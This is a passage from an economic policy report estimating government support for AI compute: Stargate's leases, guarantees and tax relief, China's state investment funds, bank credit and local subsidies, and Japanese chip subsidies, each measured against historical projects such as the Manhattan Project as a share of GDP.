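The lower end of the average counts only the DAWG's 2026 money. The upper end assumes that Congress granted the whole 2026 request for autonomous systems, most of which would be drones. Neither end includes the developers' contracts, because $200 million is the maximum value of each, not the amount the Pentagon has agreed to pay. If spent in one year, the full 2027 request would be about 0.33% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4%, but more than half would go to drones and other autonomous systems.

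## Stargate: private investment or state mobilization

Stargate is a programme to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office. The companies behind it said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal about the same amount today. Stargate's planned spending is therefore as large as that of the state project in some takeoff scenarios, but the money was to come from companies and investment funds.

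### What the partners promised

The first equity came from OpenAI, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, the software company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* promised to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" and said the project would secure American leadership in AI and help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. Trump promised executive orders to make sure the data centres had enough energy, according to Fortune (2025).

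Stargate was less new than its launch ceremony implied. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* reported that construction had already begun in Texas, probably at a site in Abilene that Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) treated the launch mainly as well-timed publicity.

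### What they have built

| Site | Planned size | Who builds or owns it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe builds, Oracle operates | Two of eight buildings running (March 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.6 GW gas plant on site | Vantage Data Centers | Construction well under way (October 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy | Probably one of SB Energy's two projects under construction (mid-2026) |
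| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 5.1 million H100 equivalents by late 2028 | Oracle owns the chips | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Pike County, Ohio | 10 GW, of which OpenAI leases about 8 | SB Energy | Not yet under construction (September 2026), first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

SoftBank controls SB Energy, a power and data-centre developer. The New Mexico projection comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI has also announced sites in Wisconsin, in Lordstown, Ohio, and near Detroit.

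Oracle has agreed to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI in addition to the Abilene site. Milam County and the Ohio lease bring the planned total to about 15 GW. If Abilene's buildings are equal in size, the two running in March 2026 had a capacity of about 0.3 GW, or 2% of the planned total.

Oracle and OpenAI had also considered expanding Abilene to about 2 GW. They dropped the idea after long negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Oracle called the reports false, but its rebuttal concerned the main campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, which were both still going ahead, rather than the canceled expansion. Meta was considering taking the expansion space.

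No published figure shows whether the partners deployed $100 billion immediately. In August 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* put all data-centre construction then under way in Texas, across all companies, at about $90 billion. Abilene, Stargate's flagship site, was the largest of several projects in that total, so it can't have absorbed $100 billion in 19 months unless the total leaves out the chips.

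Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the planned Ohio campus alone could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. That would exceed the original total for all of Stargate.

### Who pays

OpenAI mostly rents its data centres. A developer borrows to build one, and OpenAI signs a long lease that reassures the developer's lenders. In August 2026, OpenAI signed 17 leases in Ohio, each for 20 years. SB Energy reported a backlog of about $439 billion, of which $430 billion came from data centres. The $430 billion is future rent, or about $21.5 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years.

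Disclosed equity investment is far smaller. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, and the investment firm Ares added $800 million. Nvidia has committed $1.5 billion, payable when SB Energy goes public. OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares, with an estimated value of $5.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI* describes the warrants as an inducement for OpenAI to become a tenant.

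Relying on SB Energy for more than half of the planned capacity is risky. The company lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $139 million, largely because the warrants rose in value. It had never operated a data centre, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). Its share sale, meant to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, may slip into 2027.

Nvidia both supplies chips and provides finance. In autumn 2025 it pledged to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, and by July 2026 it had invested about $30 billion. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more* points out that much of that money is likely to return to Nvidia through chip sales or leases. This makes the totals less impressive, because the same dollars can appear first as an investment in OpenAI and then as OpenAI's spending on compute.

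### OpenAI asks for a backstop

In late October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House science office asking the government to extend the 35% chip tax credit to AI data centres, server makers and grid equipment. On $500 billion of spending, a 35% credit would cost up to $175 billion, more than three times what the CHIPS Act provides.

About a week later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its data centres. Government guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", she said, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Explores US Loan Guarantees to Fund $1 Trillion AI Infrastructure Push*. Critics took her use of the word "backstop" as a request for a bailout.

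Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed them for chip factories. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. Friar's correction is hard to reconcile with her original remarks, which were specific about how a guarantee would help. The correction also didn't withdraw the tax credit request.

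Nine months later Nvidia supplied what Friar had asked for, agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would have to find another tenant or sell the site before Nvidia might owe anything. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion but cut the sum after investors objected. In November 2026 its finance chief added that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and chip orders are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

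If the government had given that guarantee, it would have been worth roughly $14 billion under the European Commission's shortcut of about 13% over five years. The shortcut is meant for small companies, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale. No federal guarantee for a Stargate data centre has become public since. In its *Portsmouth Data Center* filing, SB Energy told the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates approvals for large projects, that it did not expect federal financing for the Ohio data centres.

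### What governments provide instead

| Support | What Stargate gets | Cash value |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Faster federal reviews in Ohio | Almost no public cost |
| Federal land | Use of a former uranium plant in Ohio | Tens of millions of dollars at most |
| Power | A 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio | $33.3 billion, from Japan |
| Federal loans and guarantees | None known for the data centres | Zero |
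| Federal depreciation rules | Full deduction of equipment costs in the first year | About $2 billion per $100 billion of chips |
| State and local tax relief | Sales and property tax exemptions | About $51 billion over 20 years if everything is built |
| Tariff relief | Exemption of chips and servers from the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 | No established tax given up |
| Diplomacy | The trade deal with Japan, and a site in Abu Dhabi | Counted under power |

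Heatmap News' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration planned to approve permits for the gas plant in seven months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW data centre $550 million. Crudely scaled up to OpenAI's 8 GW in Ohio, that estimate would make a year saved worth $44 billion, none of it public spending.

SB Energy's filing places the Ohio data centres on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The Energy Department nevertheless promotes Ohio as an example of putting federal land to work for AI, and some later reports still put the campus on federal land. One report gives the complex 1,501 acres. Even if all of that were federal land, it would be worth about $30 million at a generous $20,000 an acre.

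The 2025 budget law lets any company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it. Under the older depreciation schedule, a company deducted the cost of computers over six tax years. With a 21% tax rate and a 6% discount rate, deducting everything at once is worth about 2% of the purchase price. Only the owner of the chips, such as Oracle, gets this benefit, and only if it has taxable profits.

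**State and local taxes.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the usual state incentives are worth $338 million for a 100 MW data centre. At that rate, incentives for 15 GW would total the $51 billion in the table, $27 billion of it in Ohio. A Mint report allows a rough check of the Ohio figure. It says Nvidia might finance $350 billion of chips for the Ohio campus, and exempting those chips from the state's 5.75% sales tax would save the buyer about $20 billion.

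In an offer that is still a draft, Pike County (2026) proposes to exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for payments of up to $1.5 billion. Each of the 17 buildings would pay about $5.4 million a year. SB Energy plans to spend $10 billion on the first 800 MW. If the whole campus costs as much per gigawatt, the annual payment would be about 0.1% of a building's cost, far below an ordinary property tax. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because part of the cost is equipment that property tax might not cover.

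### The Ohio power plant

The Ohio gas plant is the strongest evidence that Stargate is more than a private project. Under the 2025 trade deal, Japan pledged up to $550 billion for American projects in exchange for a 15% cap on most tariffs. According to the trade magazine POWER, the US government chooses the projects. It chose the Ohio plant in February 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) attributes the plant's $33.3 billion in funding to Japan.

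The US government will own the plant, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been involved in deciding which companies get its electricity. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft discussed the site with him before OpenAI signed its lease. Choosing which AI developer receives a scarce input is close to using the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, although nobody invoked the act. Lutnick had influence because the government controlled the site's power supply, but the companies were free to build elsewhere.

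The arrangement is still mostly a plan. SB Energy said in its share-sale filing that the gas plants had not been financed or built, and that a separate SoftBank affiliate was responsible for them. Ohio regulators approved a gas plant for the campus in late November 2026, weeks after local residents voted overwhelmingly against the projects, according to SEJ's *Ohio OKs Gas Plant For Data Centers Despite Local Voter Backlash* (2026). The proposal was for 1.7 GW, less than a fifth of the planned total (Oil & Gas Watch, *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio*, 2026).

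### Is Stargate state mobilization?

People who see Stargate as a state project can point out that the president announced it, governments cleared obstacles for it, a foreign state fund owns part of it, and its founders say it serves a national purpose.

President Trump's role in Stargate is weak evidence of state mobilization. He publicized the project, but OpenAI and its partners set the budget and had already started building. His later order on the Genesis Mission is somewhat stronger evidence because it gave a federal department a task.

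Governments have helped with permits, though not consistently and not only for Stargate. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in 2026, then approved the 2.6 GW plant in Shackelford County when it resumed (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Data centres across the state now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, including a larger plant for Amazon, and the incoming governor campaigned on a new pause. Texas has treated Stargate like any other applicant, which a state mobilizing for it would be unlikely to do.

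MGX's involvement shows that Abu Dhabi is directing public money to AI, but not that the United States is. MGX has no authority over American resources. The Japanese money is better evidence of U.S. government direction because Washington decides where it goes.

The national aims are the weakest of the four points, since a company can describe almost any large investment as serving the nation. Who uses the computers matters more, and the data centres are for OpenAI. The Energy Department says only that the Ohio campus "could" support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security.

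Some people call Stargate private because Congress has appropriated nothing for its data centres, and the government neither owns them nor directs their use. In Ohio, however, the government owns at least part of the power plant, and officials helped choose OpenAI as the tenant, though they have no announced say over what it runs there.

Berg and Ho's definition of a national project leads to a similar conclusion. Stargate's headline spending matches the Manhattan Project's as a share of GDP, but the government didn't start it, and it doesn't pool OpenAI's compute with that of its competitors, which are building their own data centres. Stargate is best classified as a private programme with a state-directed power plant attached to its largest site.

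### What would have happened anyway?

Abilene would almost certainly exist, since construction began before the announcement. The other Texas sites and the New Mexico site would probably exist too, because they depend on OpenAI's demand and lenders' willingness to finance them. Meta's interest in the space OpenAI gave up at Abilene suggests someone else would have rented at least some of the capacity.

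In Ohio, by contrast, the first 800 MW will run mainly on the existing grid, so a private developer could have built it without the trade deal. The other 7.2 GW of OpenAI's lease needs new power plants, and Latitude Media considers it unlikely that the regional grid could carry the full load. The head of the local utility, AEP, said this type of investment would not be possible without the partnership, but he had an interest in saying so.

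Without the federal government, OpenAI would probably have looked for the 7.2 GW elsewhere, for example from on-site gas plants, as in Texas. Government support in Ohio may therefore have changed where the compute goes, and perhaps when it arrives, more than how much OpenAI buys. But few other sites offer power on that scale, so some of the capacity might never have been built without that support.

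### Stargate in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion over four years | No federal money known | None published | $0 to $4.5 billion | 0% to 0.015% |

The low estimate includes only money that the federal government has appropriated or lent. It certainly understates total public support, because data centres already under construction are receiving some state and local tax relief.

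The high estimate assumes that the companies build all 15 GW and spend the full $125 billion a year. State and local tax relief would then be about $2.5 billion a year over 20 years. First-year depreciation would add about $2 billion a year if 80% of the spending goes on computing equipment. Other data centres can also claim both tax breaks, so most of the $4.5 billion is a general industry subsidy rather than support specific to Stargate.

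The estimates exclude the Japanese money because the counting rules assign spending to the country that pays. Taken at face value, the $33.3 billion comes to about $5.6 billion a year over the six years to 2032. Counting it as US spending, on the grounds that Washington directs the money and will own the plant, would raise the high reading to $10.1 billion a year, or 0.03% of US GDP. Japan's economy is about a seventh the size of America's, so the plant costs it roughly 0.13% of GDP a year.

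## China's state funds, bank credit and local computing subsidies

Stargate's money comes almost entirely from companies and investors, whereas much of the money behind China's AI industry passes through the state. Chinese governments usually invest this money rather than give it away. They set up funds with state banks and state-owned firms to buy shares in chipmakers and AI companies.

### How a state fund works

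A fund's registered capital is the sum that its shareholders or partners commit to contribute. The figure appears in the public company register when the fund is created, and newspapers report it as the fund's size, but the owners pay it in stages. China Construction Bank, for example, has ten years to pay the 21.5 billion yuan it promised to the largest chip fund, according to Pan's *Tech war*.

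China's state funds draw on tax revenue and land-sale proceeds from central and local governments, and on money from state-owned banks and companies, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. National funds seldom pick companies themselves. The newest one invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds typically run by private venture capitalists, as Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Each layer adds conditions. Local officials often require a company to invest in their area, and because these officials change posts every three to five years, they favour projects that show results before they move.

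Buying shares exposes the state to losses but, unlike a grant, also lets it profit directly. In 2016 the city of Hefei's investment company put 10 million yuan into CXMT, a memory-chip start-up that had no products. CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2026, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*.

Wang writes that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. In about two thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. An investment on those terms is close to a loan, but nobody publishes the rates needed to calculate its grant equivalent.

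*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the growth of government venture funds since 2014 to a reform of China's Budget Law. The withdrawal of foreign investors also pushed the state towards this model. Their share of Chinese venture deals by value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, and in 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money going into venture funds, by Wang's figures. Part of the growth in state money therefore replaced private money that had left, instead of adding to total investment.

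Commitments to the funds also fall short of the announced targets. At the end of 2024, China had 2,178 of these government guidance funds, with 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital ($1.1 trillion, at the mid-2026 rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar). Excluding infrastructure partnerships, 2,023 funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion, or 62%. Payments, in turn, lag behind commitments.

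### Big Fund III

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is China's main national fund for chips. Its third phase was set up in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) from 19 shareholders. The CHIPS Act appropriated roughly the same amount, but mostly for grants.

| Shareholder | Stake | Promised capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 17% | about 58 billion yuan |
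| China Development Bank Capital | 10% | about 34 billion yuan |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group, a state asset manager | 8% | about 28 billion yuan |
| China Construction Bank, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China | 6.25% each | 21.5 billion yuan each |
| Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20 billion yuan |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 2.33% | 8 billion yuan |
| Eleven others, including ICBC and China National Tobacco | about 38% | about 131 billion yuan |

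The finance ministry's 58 billion yuan is the only part that clearly comes from the central budget. The five commercial banks listed promised 92.5 billion yuan between them from their own balance sheets and expect a return on it. Calling the whole 344 billion yuan "government spending" overstates the state's contribution, although the state controls the banks and presumably decided they would take part.

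There is no public figure for how much the shareholders have paid in. If they all pay evenly over ten years, as China Construction Bank may, the fund would receive 34.4 billion yuan a year. That is about 0.025% of China's GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan, and the American chip programme is the same share of US GDP.

The fund has committed 60 billion yuan to a separate AI fund. One of its own sub-funds also bought into Zhengxin Semiconductor, a company founded in Shenyang in 2025 (金融界, *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股正芯半导体*, 2026). The sub-fund and other investors raised Zhengxin's registered capital from 100,000 yuan to about 11.3 million ($1.7 million), though they may have paid more, since registered capital records only the nominal value of shares. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, through a record buyout on Shanghai's Star Market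 (Cao, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, 2026).

The first two phases, of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, had a mixed record. They backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA, which are now central to China's chip industry. But in July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of the fund's general manager, and critics still cite corruption and waste in the chip funds as a warning against state ownership of AI companies. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* replies that China has since changed strategy and manages innovation more like a platform. That may be true, but a new strategy does not remove the incentives created by passing public money through several layers of managers.

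### One sum, counted three times

In January 2025 the government registered the 60.06 billion yuan ($8.8 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported this on the day the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so R1 can't have prompted the fund.

The fund will run for 13 years and invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Big Fund III put in 60 billion yuan as the only limited partner, an investor that supplies capital but doesn't manage the fund, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The remaining 60 million yuan, 0.1% of the total, presumably came from the other partner, a Shanghai management company.

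The AI fund later invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) in DeepSeek. In total, the state promised 344.06 billion yuan. Adding the announced figures of 344 billion for Big Fund III, 60 billion for the AI fund and 1 billion for DeepSeek gives 405 billion, but this counts some money more than once, because nearly all of the AI fund's money came from Big Fund III and the DeepSeek investment came from the AI fund. The AI fund moved about a sixth of Big Fund III's money from chips into AI more broadly.

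### The trillion-yuan venture fund

Less than a year after the AI fund, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund. In February 2026 a science ministry official said the fund's estimated total size was 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion), according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

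The national fund has 100 billion yuan. Wang explains that the 1 trillion yuan headline figure is what the fund is meant to mobilize from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime, so about nine tenths of it would come from outside the fund and may never arrive. The fund has set up three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong, with 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each. Together they are about as large as the national fund or slightly larger, but adding them to its 100 billion would count the central money twice.

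The fund invests in several sectors besides AI. Its regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in fields including chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and AI.

### Credit from state banks

China's central bank lends cheaply to commercial banks that lend the money on for purposes it favours, a practice called relending. Its programme for technological innovation and equipment upgrades now offers up to 1.2 trillion yuan ($176 billion) at 1.25% interest, Xinhua reports. If banks borrowed the full amount, they would save 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) a year for each percentage point by which that rate is below the cost of their other funding, though they might keep some of the saving instead of passing it on to borrowers.

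The same Xinhua report gives larger figures for other credit. Small and medium-sized technology companies owed banks 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, about 600 billion more than a year earlier. Companies and financial institutions also issued 1.8 trillion yuan of technology bonds in 2025. Officials don't say how much of this credit went to AI, and much of the lending would have happened without government direction.

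In January 2025 Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, said it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies across the AI supply chain, partly as loans and partly through shares and bonds. If the bank lent the whole sum on the terms of the European Commission's example, where the benefit was 12% of the loan, the benefit to companies would be 24 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) a year. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the sum isn't loans and a bank can count lending it would have done anyway.

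### What provinces and cities add

In February 2025, Beijing's city government announced a 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, or 6.7 billion yuan ($1 billion) a year over its planned 15 years. Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund the same week. Guangdong province, which includes Shenzhen, has committed more than 23 billion yuan through various funds, so the two figures may overlap. Local money can also be counted in national totals, as Shanghai Guosheng's stake in Big Fund III is.

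Local governments also subsidise compute with vouchers that cover part of what a company pays to rent processing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($88 million) of these vouchers, along with 300 million yuan for the use of AI models and 100 million yuan for training data. Unlike a fund investment, a voucher gives the city no shares in the company.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount offsets a cost of the government's policy of replacing foreign technology. If the price were halved from 0.6 yuan a kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load would save about 260 million yuan ($39 million) a year. At that rate, the savings would take about nine years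 to match the $338 million that American state tax incentives are worth to a data centre of the same size.

Local support doesn't always produce useful compute. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces designated in the national plan. More than 100 have since been scrapped, and many of the finished ones stand idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Wang.

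### A two-trillion-yuan plan for data centres

China's five-year plan to 2030 prioritizes data infrastructure and outlines a nationwide computing network. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on the network over five years. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. The money would come mainly from state investment funds and sovereign debt, including government bonds with terms of more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest.

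Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, notes that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a plan, and that officials were considering adding the power grid to it, which would raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) pointed out that the USD 295 billion figure wasn't new. In January 2025, three government agencies had published guidelines for data infrastructure, which officials said at the time would attract around 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years.

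Trivium China is probably right that the two figures are one and the same, but Bloomberg's report could still matter because a forecast of total investment includes whatever companies choose to spend, whereas a plan financed mainly by sovereign debt commits the state to pay. If Beijing approves the plan in that form, the forecast would become a public spending commitment averaging 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year, or 0.29% of GDP. Including the power grid, the average would be 0.7% of GDP, not far below Apollo's peak, though most of the electricity would go to users other than AI.

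### State money in DeepSeek

State funds joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in 2026, but cautiously. The round raised more than $7.4 billion, of which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about $3 billion. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the national AI fund put in around $150 million, though earlier plans at one point had it leading the round.

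The state fund got better terms than other outside investors, who received no votes and had to keep their money for five years in a partnership that Liang manages. The fund bought its shares directly, can vote and can sell when it likes, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters couldn't fully verify. But at a valuation of more than $50 billion, the fund's $150 million buys at most 0.3% of DeepSeek. That is too small a share of the votes to decide anything, so the stake more likely gives Beijing access to the company than control of it.

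State-backed investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% of the first, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, a Taiwanese summary of a report by The Information, an American technology publication. The round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion), so their share was about 28 billion yuan ($4.2 billion). China Mobile and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan, and China Telecom and the insurer China Life also took part.

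The state-backed investors' 28 billion yuan bought less than 5% of DeepSeek at the round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, about half the share that the US government holds in Intel. DeepSeek's two largest outside investors are still Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both listed companies. Even if the state-backed investors paid the market price and so gave no subsidy, their purchase is evidence that Beijing wants state-owned firms to hold a stake in China's best-known AI company.

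### Why the estimates of the total differ

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | The government's part of AI capital expenditure, forecast for 2025 | up to 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) |
| SCCEI | Government venture investment in AI-related firms over about a decade | about $21 billion |
| Bloomberg | The draft data-centre plan, averaged over five years | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) |
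| 2025 budget | All science and technology | 1.24 trillion yuan ($182 billion) |

Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital expenditure would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in 2025, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). Tech Wire Asia reports that the government was forecast to provide up to 400 billion yuan, more than half of the total.

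It also conflicts with an estimate by researchers led by Zhang Yu at Renmin University in Beijing, who expected China's big technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Adding the government's 400 billion gives 890 billion, well above Bank of America's total. The likeliest explanation is that the two figures overlap. Zhang's companies include the three big state-owned telecoms operators, and Bank of America may have counted their data centres as government spending. The public total could therefore change by tens of billions of yuan depending on whether China Mobile is counted as a company or as part of the state.

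SCCEI's figure comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* combines three databases of Chinese investments from 2000 to 2023. Where one fund had invested in another, the paper traces the money further, linking more than 90% of it to specific firms. This avoids the double counting that inflates sums of announcements. The paper estimates a total of $912 billion over the past decade, of which $210 billion (23%) went to AI-related firms.

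The $210 billion may be too high for two reasons. SCCEI's brief first says that the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, but later says that the researchers identified just over 9,000. The smaller number fits better, because the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private funding make up 52% of the government portfolio, which implies about 7,900 government-backed firms. If the 23% share is based on a much looser definition of AI, the true share is lower. The $912 billion may also include money that guidance funds had raised but not yet invested, because it is close to their 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments ($895 billion at the rate Wang uses).

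The science budget covers every field of research, so it is useful only as a ceiling on one kind of spending. All of these estimates could also be incomplete. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* argues that China's spending may be higher than the usual comparisons show, because state-backed telecoms operators and many smaller firms do much of the building.

### Has China already mobilized?

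Pan calls Big Fund III an example of China's "whole nation" approach, and there is a good case that the state already directs the industry. The state supplies most new venture capital, and private investors, cities and founders move into whatever sector Beijing names. After the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in 2023, for example, more than 150 manufacturers entered that market within two years. Of the AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government's first. SCCEI reads this as private investors following the state's signal, though it could also mean that government funds invest at an earlier stage.

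The case that headlines overstate China's effort is stronger on the amounts of money. The announced totals for Big Fund III, the AI fund, the venture fund and the data-centre plan add up to 3.4 trillion yuan, but the capital legally promised to the national funds is about 444 billion, or 13% of that. Trivium China calls even the 2 trillion yuan plan "peanuts" beside American spending. Capital Group, an investment firm, expects capital spending by large Chinese technology companies to rise from $57 billion in 2025 to $118 billion in 2026, against $791 billion for the American ones, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

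Those figures also suggest that the state's share of Chinese AI investment is falling. Bank of America forecast that the government would pay for up to two thirds of it in 2025. If companies spend $118 billion in 2026 and the state spends $59 billion, the state's share will be one third. The two estimates use different categories, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, Chinese AI now seems to depend more on corporate money than is commonly assumed.

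Government venture funds reach every province and are overrepresented in poorer ones, partly because rules require local funds to invest locally. In AI 2027, by contrast, China gathers its chips in one zone in mid-2026. The draft data-centre plan comes closer to this because it would link the scattered centres into a single network by 2028, but Alibaba and Tencent would keep control of their own data centres.

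China has therefore mobilized much more than the United States in its control over investment, but it is not yet spending an exceptional share of its GDP. Wang considers the system both wasteful and effective, and thinks it works partly through waste, because too many companies enter, prices collapse, and the survivors' products are cheap enough to export, as happened with electric cars. This could help China spread AI through its economy for less money. It is less clear that it would help anyone train the most advanced model, which requires one company to have a great deal of compute.

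### China in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 trillion yuan ($500 billion) | 444 billion yuan ($65 billion) | Not published | $6.5 billion to $59 billion | 0.03% to 0.29% |

The low end of the average is the registered capital of Big Fund III and the national venture fund, spread over ten years. The capital is counted at face value because the funds' investment terms are secret. Most of this money is for chips. The AI fund alone, spread over its 13 years, comes to 4.6 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) a year.

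The high end is the upper limit of Bank of America's forecast for 2025. It excludes bank credit because loans for data centres finance spending that the forecast already counts. It would be higher if the forecast doesn't fully include the state-owned operators' own investment. The high end is nine times the low end, mainly because the two count different spending as the state's. Even the high end is below the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4%.

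## Chip subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Nearly every AI chip that Nvidia sells depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan produces most of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*, and TSMC makes the processors for AI servers there. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that data moves faster. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all HBM. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, again mostly in Taiwan.

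Japan supplies many of the chemicals, wafers and machines that chip factories use, but makes few advanced processors. Its share of the world chip market has fallen from about 50% in the late 1980s to about 10%, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026).

Much of the money these governments spend is a supply-security subsidy, which aims to keep chip factories in a country or attract new ones. It funds manufacturing capacity regardless of who buys the chips. One way to distinguish it from spending on AI itself is to ask whether it would still serve its purpose if demand for AI collapsed.

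TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, easily pass that test. The Japanese government offered up to 476 billion yen for the first and 732 billion yen for the second, a total of about 1.2 trillion yen ($7.5 billion at 160 yen to the dollar). The first plant mainly makes chips for cars and camera sensors, using technology several generations too old for AI processors. TSMC has since promised to upgrade its technology in Japan, so the second plant may contribute more to AI.

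### Japan's 10 trillion yen

In November 2024 the Japanese government promised at least 10 trillion yen ($63 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. About 6 trillion yen was for grants and commissioned research, and the other 4 trillion was for financial support such as share purchases and loan guarantees, with no fixed split between them. The government hoped to attract 50 trillion yen in public and private investment over ten years.

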